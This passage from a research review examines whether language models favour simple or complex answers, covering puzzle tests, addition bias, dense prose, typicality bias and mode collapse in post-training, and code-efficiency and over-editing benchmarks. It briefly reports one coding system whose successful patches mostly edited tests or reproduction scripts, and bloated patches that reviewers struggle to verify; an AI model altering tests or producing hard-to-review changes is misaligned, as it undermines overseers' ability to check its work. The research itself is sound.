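These failures could reflect a preference for narrow explanations or an inability to find broad ones. The results with worked examples are more consistent with inability. Models got better at finding the simplest explanation at heights three and four when they were given eight solved puzzles of the same height as the test puzzle. They didn't improve significantly when the eight examples were of height one, although those answers were also the simplest explanations. The models apparently needed examples of how to work through a tall tree, not just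 evidence that the right answers were simple. Training on the puzzles also helped little with tall trees. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, by 11 percentage points at height one but by only 1.5 at height four.

The mistakes also complicate the idea that models take the simplest option. Some answers reversed a link, turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats", or mentioned things that weren't in the puzzle. Others ignored the tree and listed unnecessary hypotheses, or just repeated observations. Repeating observations is easiest because it requires no search for a general rule, but the resulting explanation is much longer and more complex than one rule that covers them all.

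### Regular and irregular patterns

The puzzles have a best answer, so a model's answers reflect both its ability and its preferences. Choices between equally good options avoid this problem. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* includes nine tasks in which models choose between orderly and chaotic images. The researchers told seven models to choose at random, didn't let them write out their reasoning, and repeated each task 50 times at temperature 1.

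Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite consistently favoured clean, regular patterns, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly favoured mildly irregular ones. Overall, the choices were closer to random than in most other parts of the benchmark. Much smaller visual differences sometimes had far larger effects. When one of four identical roses had a 1% blur, too slight for a casual viewer to notice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked that rose 44 times out of 50 in English and every time in Chinese. Every model chose the option labelled "Recommended" an overwhelming share of the time.

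The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that models generally prefer simple patterns. This conclusion is limited because the models were instructed to choose at random. A model might favour regular patterns more strongly if a user asked for a good logo or a clear page layout.

### Adding rather than removing

Psychologists call people's habit of adding things when they could take something away addition bias. If language models share it, their revisions may become more complex than necessary. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested several models on short tasks that could be done by adding or removing something, and asked most of the questions 1,000 times each.

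In one task, a model had to turn "abb" into a palindrome, a string that reads the same forwards and backwards, by adding or removing one letter. It could add an "a" to get "abba" or remove the "a" to get "bb". Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a letter every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 99.5% of its correct answers. Switching the order of "add" and "remove" in the question controlled for a preference for whichever word came first.

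Results varied more on the other tasks. In one, the model had to say how to make two Lego towers, of five and four bricks, the same height with the fewest pieces. In others, it had to change a sandwich recipe that included banana, improve a soup, or edit a summary it had written itself.

| Result, % of valid answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers: adds a brick | 76.4 | 100 | 1.9 |
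| Banana sandwich: adds an ingredient | 63.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Soup with 5 ingredients: only adds | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Soup with 50 ingredients: only adds | 27.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Soup with 50 ingredients: only removes | 37.6 | 10.7 | 28.9 |
| Own summary: makes it longer | 1.6 | 40.8 | not tested |

The soup with 50 ingredients provides the strongest evidence of a bias towards complexity. The recipe already included tofu, pumpkin, coconut milk and radishes, yet most of each model's answers still added something, usually while removing something else. The answers for the short recipe are weaker evidence, because a soup of broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning could well use another ingredient. In the tower task, adding a brick takes the same effort as removing one, so a model that always adds the brick has a consistent habit but isn't rejecting a simpler solution.

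Two of the three models tested, by contrast, shortened their own summaries most of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 98.4% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 59.2%. Mistral 7B, a small model, lengthened its own summary in 59.4% of cases and a summary attributed to someone else in 75.1%.

The set-up may also have encouraged human-like answers, because Santagata and De Nobili told the models to imagine being "a regular person" answering a question for a scientific study. A model that added a brick could have been imitating what people usually do. If so, its answer would reflect how common that choice is as much as how complex it is. The models tested are also more than two years old.

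*Influence of Solution Efficiency and Valence of Instruction* (2024) compared GPT-4 with people in four preregistered experiments, using 680 runs of the model and 588 participants in the United States. The task was either to make a grid symmetrical or to edit a summary, and addition bias was present overall. Because the two studies agree, the effect is unlikely to depend on one set of prompts, but the reversals in the table mean that no single figure describes how much models add.

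### Shorter sentences that are harder to read

Wording that is simpler for the writer can be harder for the reader. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading. These include nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), stacks of three or more nouns, long distances between related words, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail". The researchers compared chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models with film subtitles, posts on a question-and-answer site and student essays.

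All nine recent models in the study used inanimate subjects of this kind and rare word sequences more often than the human writers did. In chats, most also put related words farther apart, stacked more nouns, and more often left out the optional "that" in phrases such as "the house the contractors built".

Differences in subject matter could explain some of this, since film dialogue isn't much like a conversation with an assistant. Clark and colleagues therefore used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps the meaning roughly the same but changes the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model had another way to express the same content and didn't use it. For most models and most constructions, the original text had more of the difficult forms than the translated text. The effects were smaller in essays, and some disappeared.

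Translation programs favour frequent wordings, so the test partly measures how unusual a model's language is, which makes it useful evidence about common choices. The recent models often used word pairs that never occurred in the reference collections of human text, rather than always picking the most familiar phrase. In the Olmo family, whose makers release models from several stages of training, the effect grew from the base model to the assistant and again to the reasoning model. The trend can also reverse between releases, as when Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty.

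Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code favours compact language, because it rewards correct answers without rewarding clarity. To test whether such pressure could have this effect, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Correct sentences earned a reward, minus a penalty for length. Every event had two correct wordings, and usually one was shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that".

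Without the length penalty, repeated training runs ended with anything from 0% to 100% short wordings. With even the smallest penalty, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time in the two optional-"that" constructions it was trained on. These figures are for training without a second penalty, which limits how far a model can drift from its original behaviour. Adding that penalty made the shift more gradual. People, by contrast, use both wordings and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. The model's tendency to use short wordings carried over to other constructions with an optional "that", which weren't in the training examples, but to only one of four unrelated constructions, the choice between forms such as "the shop's sales" and "the sales of the shop".

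### From small tasks to real work

The length-penalty experiment comes closest to identifying a cause, because the researchers changed the penalty while holding the task fixed and saw the preference change. Testing an untrained GPT-2 on number sequences gave similar control by removing the influence of training text. Such control is possible only because the tasks are small. Clark and colleagues couldn't observe the training of the leading commercial models, so it remains a hypothesis that a length penalty explains those models' difficult prose.

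A model's preference in one small task also doesn't reliably predict its preference in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick to the shorter tower but almost never added anything to the banana sandwich. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always removed a brick but nearly always added to a short soup recipe. Because preferences can reverse between bricks and recipes, these percentages can't predict how often a coding assistant will add a new function when it could have deleted an old one.

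Clark and colleagues' translation test used the same models and measures across settings, but several effects were larger in chats and coding sessions, which ran for many turns, than in essays written from a single prompt. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges put more pressure on a model to compress what it writes. Most of the other experiments used single replies, so they could miss habits that develop over a long session.

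Real work also gives a model reasons to revise its answer. A program can fail its tests, a colleague can object to a design, and an unnecessary component can cause trouble months later. In the tower puzzle, both answers are correct and neither causes problems later. Finding out whether addition bias contributes to over-long code patches therefore requires comparing model-written and human fixes to the same bugs.

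## Preference data and how ratings strengthen common answers

In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a small deliberate reward for short wording turned a mixed habit into a nearly uniform one. Human ratings may have a similar effect by accident. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ratings favour familiar text, and that this typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse. On this account, post-training can make a model's most probable answer nearly certain even when the alternatives are just as good.

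### A reward for familiar text

Developers collect preference data by having people score a model's answers or pick the better of two. A standard model of these choices gives each answer y to a prompt x a numerical reward r(x, y). The chance that a rater prefers answer i to answer j then depends on the difference in reward:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into three parts:

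r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The middle term measures how typical the text is by π_ref(y | x), the probability that the base model would give this answer. Typicality bias means that α is positive. Zhang and colleagues expect this because psychology experiments have found that people like familiar things and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

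Training then looks for a distribution of answers, π, that earns a high reward without moving far from the base model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Inserting the three-part reward turns the typicality term into exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref to the power α/β. The noise multiplies every answer by the same amount, so it cancels in the rescaling. What remains is

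π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. This is the same as sampling from the base model at temperature 1/γ.

Suppose the three forecasting methods would serve the 200 shops equally well, and the base model recommends them with the invented probabilities used earlier. Then the row for γ = 2 matches the earlier result for T = 0.5.

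| | Boosted trees | Last week's figure | Hierarchical model | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (γ = 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.30 bits |
| γ = 2 (α equals β) | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 bits |
| γ = 5 (α is four times β) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.20 bits |

Differences in quality can still outweigh typicality. For the hierarchical model to become as probable as boosted trees, which start out six times as likely, its true quality has to be higher by (α + β) ln 6. Without typicality bias, the required lead would be β ln 6, which shrinks towards zero as developers weaken the penalty. The bias adds α ln 6, or about 1.8α, however weak the penalty is.

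### The test on rated answers

To find out whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used ratings from *HelpSteer*, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected at NVIDIA. About 200 annotators in the United States scored some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers, matched so that both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness score. The answer with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α, which measures the strength of this tendency, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it in relative typicality raised an answer's chance of getting the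 higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

In four other preference data sets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the comparison didn't control for correctness, and in one data set GPT-4 rated the answers instead of people.

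The association looks solid, but its cause is less clear. Two answers with the same correctness score can differ in clarity, and clear text also tends to be probable text. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between helpfulness and coherence. They also used a base model's perplexity, which is computed from average log-probability per token, as an automatic measure of coherence. Part of α may therefore reflect a preference for clear writing, which belongs in r_true. Matching the pairs on coherence as well as correctness would help separate the preference for clear text from the preference for probable text.

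The fitted value of α is also hard to use in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the fit used the average per token. If every answer has 100 tokens, the matching exponent is 1 + α/(100β). With α = 0.57, this is 1.06 when β is 0.1 and 6.7 when β is 0.001. The values of 2 and 5 in the table are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any real model. On the fitted scale, a sixfold difference in probability between two 100-token answers would raise the odds of a rater preferring the likelier one by only 1%.

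The HelpSteer answers were also short, averaging about 500 characters. They all came from one 43-billion-parameter model, and many of the prompts asked for rewriting, summarising or extracting. Ratings of such answers are weak evidence of how people would judge advice on statistical methods.

### Narrowing without biased raters

Collapse doesn't require biased raters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same exact solution and compare any two answers:

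log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

R is the reward used in training. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays as it was in the base model, so the three forecasting methods would keep their original probabilities. But a small β magnifies any difference in reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, if two answers were equally likely in the base model and one earns 0.1 more reward, it becomes more than 10^43 times likelier than the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes.

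Such small differences could come from typicality bias or from an arbitrary flaw in the reward. Typicality bias favours the answer that was already most probable, while an arbitrary flaw could favour a rare or elaborate one. A weak penalty can also help an unusual method when it is the better choice. If the hierarchical model's reward is 0.1 higher than that of boosted trees, the hierarchical model becomes the more probable recommendation once β drops below 0.1 / ln 6, or about 0.056.

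### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model whose answers have collapsed may still be able to describe the alternatives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target distribution, such as A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and asked for one draw per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Swapping the two probabilities switched the fixed answer to B, so the instruction did affect its answers.

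Error here is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Always answering A in the example has an error of 0.3. Over five tasks, plain sampling had an average error of 0.52. The best of seven modified prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, reduced it only to 0.43. Describing the distribution had an error of 0.03.

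Raising the temperature wouldn't have solved the problem. For some targets, the top answer's score z was more than 14 above the runner-up's. Recovering a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2. GPT-4o also strongly favoured certain answers when there was no target to match. Asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52%.

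The error of 0.03 isn't very informative, because repeating probabilities already in the prompt is easy. Jang and colleagues' test on 100 opinion-poll questions was harder, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. When GPT-4o answered as 100 simulated respondents with given demographic characteristics, the pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real polls. Asking once for the whole distribution, essentially the verbalized sampling that Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy, gave an error of 0.22. In a smaller set of repeated trials, 57% of respondent-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times.

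A model that recommends boosted trees on every call might therefore be able to list, if asked, several methods that forecasters use and roughly how often they use each, so its repeated answer is weak evidence of what else it has learned.

Instruction tuning made sampling worse in all three model families where Jang and colleagues compared a tuned model with its base model. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models also sampled poorly, since each failed on both uneven five-way targets. Additional training alone doesn't seem to be responsible, because a version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on code, but no instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17.

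### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Post-training often has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on example answers. Preference training, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs in which one answer ranks above the other. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass a program's check. Typicality bias in ratings affects the model mainly through the preference stage, so if its range of answers narrows earlier, that needs another explanation.

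Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety in answers to DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in a factual test and measured the share of questions for which all ten fell into a single group of similar answers. For Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B, the share was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, conclude that most of the narrowing happens before preference training. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from four models in the Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 families. After supervised fine-tuning, a model's answers to the same prompt already read like paraphrases of one another, and later training stages made them only slightly more alike. They left base models out of this comparison because those models need a different kind of prompt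 to give coherent answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The paper follows two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, which went through the same three training stages but on different data. Its results appear below, along with Liu's results, Jang and colleagues' figures for OLMo-2, and Zhang and colleagues' figures for poems by Tulu 3.

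| Model and measure | Base model | After example answers | After preference pairs | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: questions with one group of answers | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | no such stage |
| OLMo-2: distance from the target distribution | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Tulu 3 70B: variety of poems | 45% | 21% | 11% | not listed |
| Olmo 3 Think: share of variety kept | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
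| Olmo 3 Instruct: share of variety kept | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Higher numbers mean narrower answers in the first two rows, and lower numbers do in the others. Think lost most of its variety while learning from 2.3 million worked answers by just two other models. Instruct learned from a broader mixture and lost more at the preference stage. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the first-stage Think model, which had already narrowed, and then regained some variety. Still, it makes a single cause unlikely.

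The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. Liu found almost no collapse in a small Tulu 3 model, where 0.5% of questions had a single group of answers, while poems by the 70-billion-parameter version lost about three quarters of their variety. Liu counts only questions where all ten answers fall into one group, so the measure misses answers that become more alike without all matching. The count also depends on how similarity is defined. In Liu's main test, 40% of questions had a single group when answers were grouped by shared word pairs, and 79% when they were grouped by similarity of meaning.

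Variety of wording can rise while variety of meaning falls. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues' score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while their score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Ten recommendations can likewise be worded differently and all be for the same method.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, so the model was giving a narrower range of correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from the model giving fewer wrong answers.

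These results limit how much typicality bias in ratings can explain. Mistral-7B became a much worse sampler, although its public description mentions only supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' figures for poems show a larger drop before the preference stage (about 25 percentage points) than during it (10). Example answers written by other assistants might pass on narrowness that ratings caused in those assistants, but none of these studies tests that effect separately. Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that it can leave a model too varied.

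The explanation based on reward maximisation also has a problem, because Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety on average. The exact solution describes perfect optimisation, and real training may stop well short of it.

### Defaults already present in the base model

Fortier and colleagues argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences the base model already has. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics, and then asked for new metaphors on those topics. When the training metaphor used an image the model already favoured, such as time as a river, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, depending on the topic. When the training metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing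 about rivers. The model needed five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in its training data to adopt it.

The base Llama model could also behave like an assistant without fine-tuning. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help," it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. With a plain prompt, its comparisons were much more varied and included rubber bands and worms.

Enough examples in the training data can apparently also make a model favor a particular answer. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite work that traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In their own study of 20 models, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average.

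In the Llama family, the leading metaphor sometimes changed between the base model and the assistant, which fits the typicality formula poorly. The formula raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which doesn't change their order, so among equally good answers the leading one should stay the same. This isn't a decisive objection, because the metaphors may differ in quality and the base model's leading metaphor also depended on the wording of the prompt.

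### From common to simple

The formula for γ does not include complexity. In the table of forecasting methods, the probability of the simplest option, reusing last week's figure, falls from 0.3 to 0.03 at γ = 5. The same process would produce a simple default if the base model's most probable choice were simple, as linear regression might be for a model that had learned mostly from the users in Kaggle's surveys. A fixed preference for either regression or boosted trees would therefore not be evidence that raters reward simplicity.

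The formula strengthens whichever options are most probable under the base model for a given prompt, and these may not be the ones that appear most often in its training data. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in the pretraining text didn't by itself predict which metaphor would dominate.

In the formula, every extra token lowers the log-probability of the whole answer, so raters who rewarded log-probability would tend to prefer shorter answers. Actual ratings slightly favor longer answers. In Wang and colleagues' data, helpfulness had a correlation of +0.26 with verbosity and +0.24 with complexity, which they defined as the expertise needed to write the answer. In the follow-up data set, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the corresponding correlations are weaker, at +0.06 and +0.18.

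These correlations are small and don't hold correctness fixed, so they don't prove that raters like complexity for its own sake. They also concern the text of an answer, and an expert-sounding paragraph can recommend a very simple method. In a better test, raters would compare recommendations of equally accurate methods, and the more common method would be the more complex one in half of the pairs. Raters with a pure typicality bias would choose the common method in every pair, while raters who valued simplicity would choose the simpler method whether or not it was common.

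## Benchmarks comparing model-written and human code

Suppose a program has to check a list of 100,000 customer numbers for duplicates. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes about 5 billion comparisons (100,000 × 99,999 / 2) if there are no duplicates. A hash set is a data structure that calculates where to store each item from the item itself, so the program can check almost immediately whether a number is already in the set. The whole list then needs only about 100,000 lookups. At ten million steps per second, comparing every pair takes more than eight minutes, while using the hash set takes a hundredth of a second.

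In Python, the faster program for checking whether a list contains duplicates is also shorter. One line can turn the list into a set and check whether the set is smaller than the list, while comparing every pair takes two nested loops and a test. (In C, which has no built-in hash set, the nested loops would be shorter.) A model that compares every pair in Python has chosen the most naive method, but not the shortest or fastest program. The slower method does no harm on a list of 20 items, which needs only 190 comparisons. How models compare with human programmers also depends on whether speed, structure or length is measured.

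### Slow but correct programs

In *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs*, Islam, Jonnala and colleagues (2025) measured how much energy model-written programs use. They gave 20 models 878 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model had up to 25 attempts per problem to write a Python program that passed 100 tests, and the researchers kept the first one that did. They ran each program five times, subtracted the computer's idle consumption, and compared the result with that of a human solution from LeetCode's discussion forum. Eleven of the models solved a common set of 576 problems, and the table shows six of those models.

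| Author of the programs | Average energy, joules | Relative to human | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.46 | 1 | – |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 6.37 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 6.63 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.74 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.52 | 1.93 | 2.44 |
| Grok 2 | 10.93 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.15 | 2.04 | 1.06 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro needed the fewest attempts but wrote the least efficient programs, so success at passing tests is a poor guide to efficiency. The typical difference in running time between model-written and human programs was also very small in absolute terms. DeepSeek-v3's programs ran for 80 milliseconds on average, and the human ones for 69.

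On easy problems, every model's code used about as much energy as the human code. The gaps were largest on problems involving dynamic programming, backtracking and bit manipulation, where the worst programs from GPT-4o used 46 times as much energy as the human solution, those from Llama 3.3 70B 149 times and those from Gemini 1.5 Pro 449 times. Dynamic programming means storing the answers to smaller problems instead of recomputing them, which can save a great deal of computation. For example, calculating the 40th Fibonacci number by plain recursion takes about 330 million function calls, but a program that stores each number needs only 39 additions.

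A few inefficient programs can account for the whole gap between a model's average energy use and the human average. If the human solutions to all 576 problems used equal amounts of energy, a model whose programs matched them on 575 problems but used 99 times as much on the other would have an average 17% higher. A ratio of 1.17 therefore doesn't mean that a model usually picks a slower algorithm.

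*EffiBench-X* (2025), a benchmark of 26 models in six programming languages, reports that the best model, Qwen3-32B, averaged about 62% of human efficiency, with considerable variation by language. Both studies tested models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

### Why correct code can be slow

Part of the gap arises because Islam and colleagues used the most efficient human solutions on LeetCode's forum. A model as good as a typical programmer would lose nearly every comparison of this kind. If a model and 50 people wrote equally good programs, with the same random variation in speed, the fastest human program would beat the model's 50 times out of 51 on average.

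Slow programs may also pass the tests. If the test lists have 20 items, a program that compares every pair will pass, and so will one that uses a hash set. Islam and colleagues stopped at the first program that passed, so their procedure didn't encourage a model to improve a correct but slow answer. Training that rewards a model for passing tests would also fail to favor faster programs, unless the tests include large inputs or strict time limits.

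Another possible cause is the training text. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) includes a survey of 58 practitioners and researchers, who said that they put correctness first and optimise by hand only when necessary. If public code reflects these priorities, slow methods that work will be common in training data. None of these studies varied the training text, so this remains a conjecture. It would also explain a preference for common algorithms, not for simple ones.

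Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence of such a preference in *code_transformed*. They searched models' written reasoning about Codeforces contest problems for the names of techniques, and compared these with the site's labels, which list techniques that suit each problem. When GPT-4.1 worked in C or C++, its reasoning mentioned a listed technique for 38% of problems and an unlisted one for 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models rely on a limited set of mainstream algorithms. The measure is crude, though, because a model can use a technique without naming it, or name one and then reject it.

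*Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* also shows that the same group of models can write code that is too simple or too complicated. The researchers examined 492 short Python programs by three small models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma. They judged that 18.5% used an algorithm whose running time grows faster than necessary as the input grows, and that 17.5% had an unnecessary "else" branch. The models were weak, with logic faults in 68.5% of their programs, so these percentages don't carry over to current systems. The survey respondents, who mostly used stronger commercial models, had also noticed both tendencies. One complained of "unnecessarily long or complex code (for simple tasks)", and another of "oversimplification to the point of uselessness" on larger tasks.

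### Branches and maintainability

Cyclomatic complexity measures how much a program branches. It treats the program as a graph, with steps as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges:

C = E − N + 2P

E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate pieces, usually one. For a single piece, C is the number of decision points plus one. Each "if", "for" or "while" adds a decision point. The program that compares every pair of customer numbers has two loops and one test, so its complexity is 4. The one-line version with a hash set has no decision points, because the branching happens inside Python's own code, so its complexity is 1.

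Xu and colleagues compared human submissions to Codeforces from before 2020 with solutions by 11 models to 200 of the same problems. They generated 32 solutions per problem. In C and C++, every model except Gemma-3-27B wrote code with lower cyclomatic complexity than the human code, but in Python every model's code was more complex.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models are more used to solving algorithmic problems in C and C++. Another possible explanation for the reversal is that contestants who choose Python rely more on compact built-in operations. Either way, no general tendency towards simple or complex structure fits the results for both Python and C/C++. In Python, models generally wrote more concise code when shown an accepted human solution than when given only the problem, but in C and C++ the opposite happened.

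The same study calculated a maintainability index, which combines several counts into one score:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln S

Here S is the number of lines, and V grows with the number of operators, variables and constants. Human code had the lowest score in C and C++ and the second lowest in Python. This may not mean that models write more maintainable programs, because the score depends heavily on length. Doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 11 points, while ten extra branches lower it by only 2.3. A second version of the index adds 50 sin √(2.4r), where r is the proportion of comments. At r = 0.2 this adds about 32 points, so a tangled program with many comments can easily score higher than a clean one with none.

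Contest code is also an undemanding standard, since contestants write under time pressure and rarely have to maintain the result. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) likewise used human Python solutions from contest and practice sites, which they compared with GPT-4o's solutions. They used SonarQube, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. SonarQube flagged far fewer "bugs" in GPT-4o's code. It also estimated that the average issue in an introductory exercise would take 3.75 minutes to fix in GPT-4o's code and 7.2 minutes in the human code. For competition problems, the estimates were closer, at 6.1 minutes for GPT-4o's code and 7.0 for the human code.

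When the researchers ran a sample of 15 solutions of each kind, however, all the human programs passed their tests, but only eight of GPT-4o's did. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 240 problems wrote the cleanest code by SonarQube's standards, yet only seven of its 15 programs passed. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that clean code doesn't always work. SonarQube's "bugs" are warnings, and the human programs had already passed the most important test, which is whether they work.

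### Repairs that rewrite working code

When a model repairs existing code, it can change too much. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small faults in correct solutions to 400 Python problems. Reversing the planted change gave them a minimal repair for every problem, and half of these repairs changed a single token. They measured excess as

excess = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(minimal repair, faulty code)

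where d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. If a function has 100 tokens, the minimal repair replaces one and the model replaces 30, the excess is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29.

In one case, moving a boundary by one was enough to fix the function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions and a procedure for resampling a curve. Both repairs passed the same five tests. Among models whose five attempts at this fault all worked, the median repair ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines. Strong models didn't consistently make smaller edits. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the programs with an average excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

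Zhu and colleagues also classified 530 working repairs with a large excess. In 64%, the model had added defensive checks or fallbacks, and in 63% it had solved the task from scratch instead of patching the fault. More than a third changed the function's outputs or side effects. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern well, because models were best at repairing incorrect list-slice boundaries, and those repairs had the largest excess.

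Some large repairs are legitimate alternatives, but in a blind check of 100 repairs with a high excess, 82% of those that could be judged contained unnecessary edits. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs, and the majority nearly always found the one with the smaller excess easier to review. This is the clearest evidence of a bias towards complexity in code, because the simpler solution is known to exist and to work.

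### Longer patches to whole projects

For larger tasks, no repair is guaranteed to be minimal, so researchers compare a model's patch (its set of changes) with the developer's. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined successful patches by 28 systems on its leaderboard in November 2025. Every system changed more lines than the developers did, with a median of 122% more. The median increase in cyclomatic complexity was 44% larger than the developers'. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on this benchmark and argues that bloated patches are hard for people to verify.

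Luo and colleagues divide the size of each patch by the size of the developer's patch and average the ratios. A 20-line patch in place of a one-line fix counts as 1,900% more, so a few such cases can dominate a system's average. One system averaged 15,143% more changed lines, but 320 of its 341 successful patches included edits to tests or scripts for reproducing the fault.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined whether the extra changes were necessary in 7,660 successful runs by 18 recent models, all using the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. A program divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded.

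The paper gives the example of a date parser that crashes on empty text. An agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, an extra type check, a renamed variable and a debugging message. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so one of the four blocks is needed.

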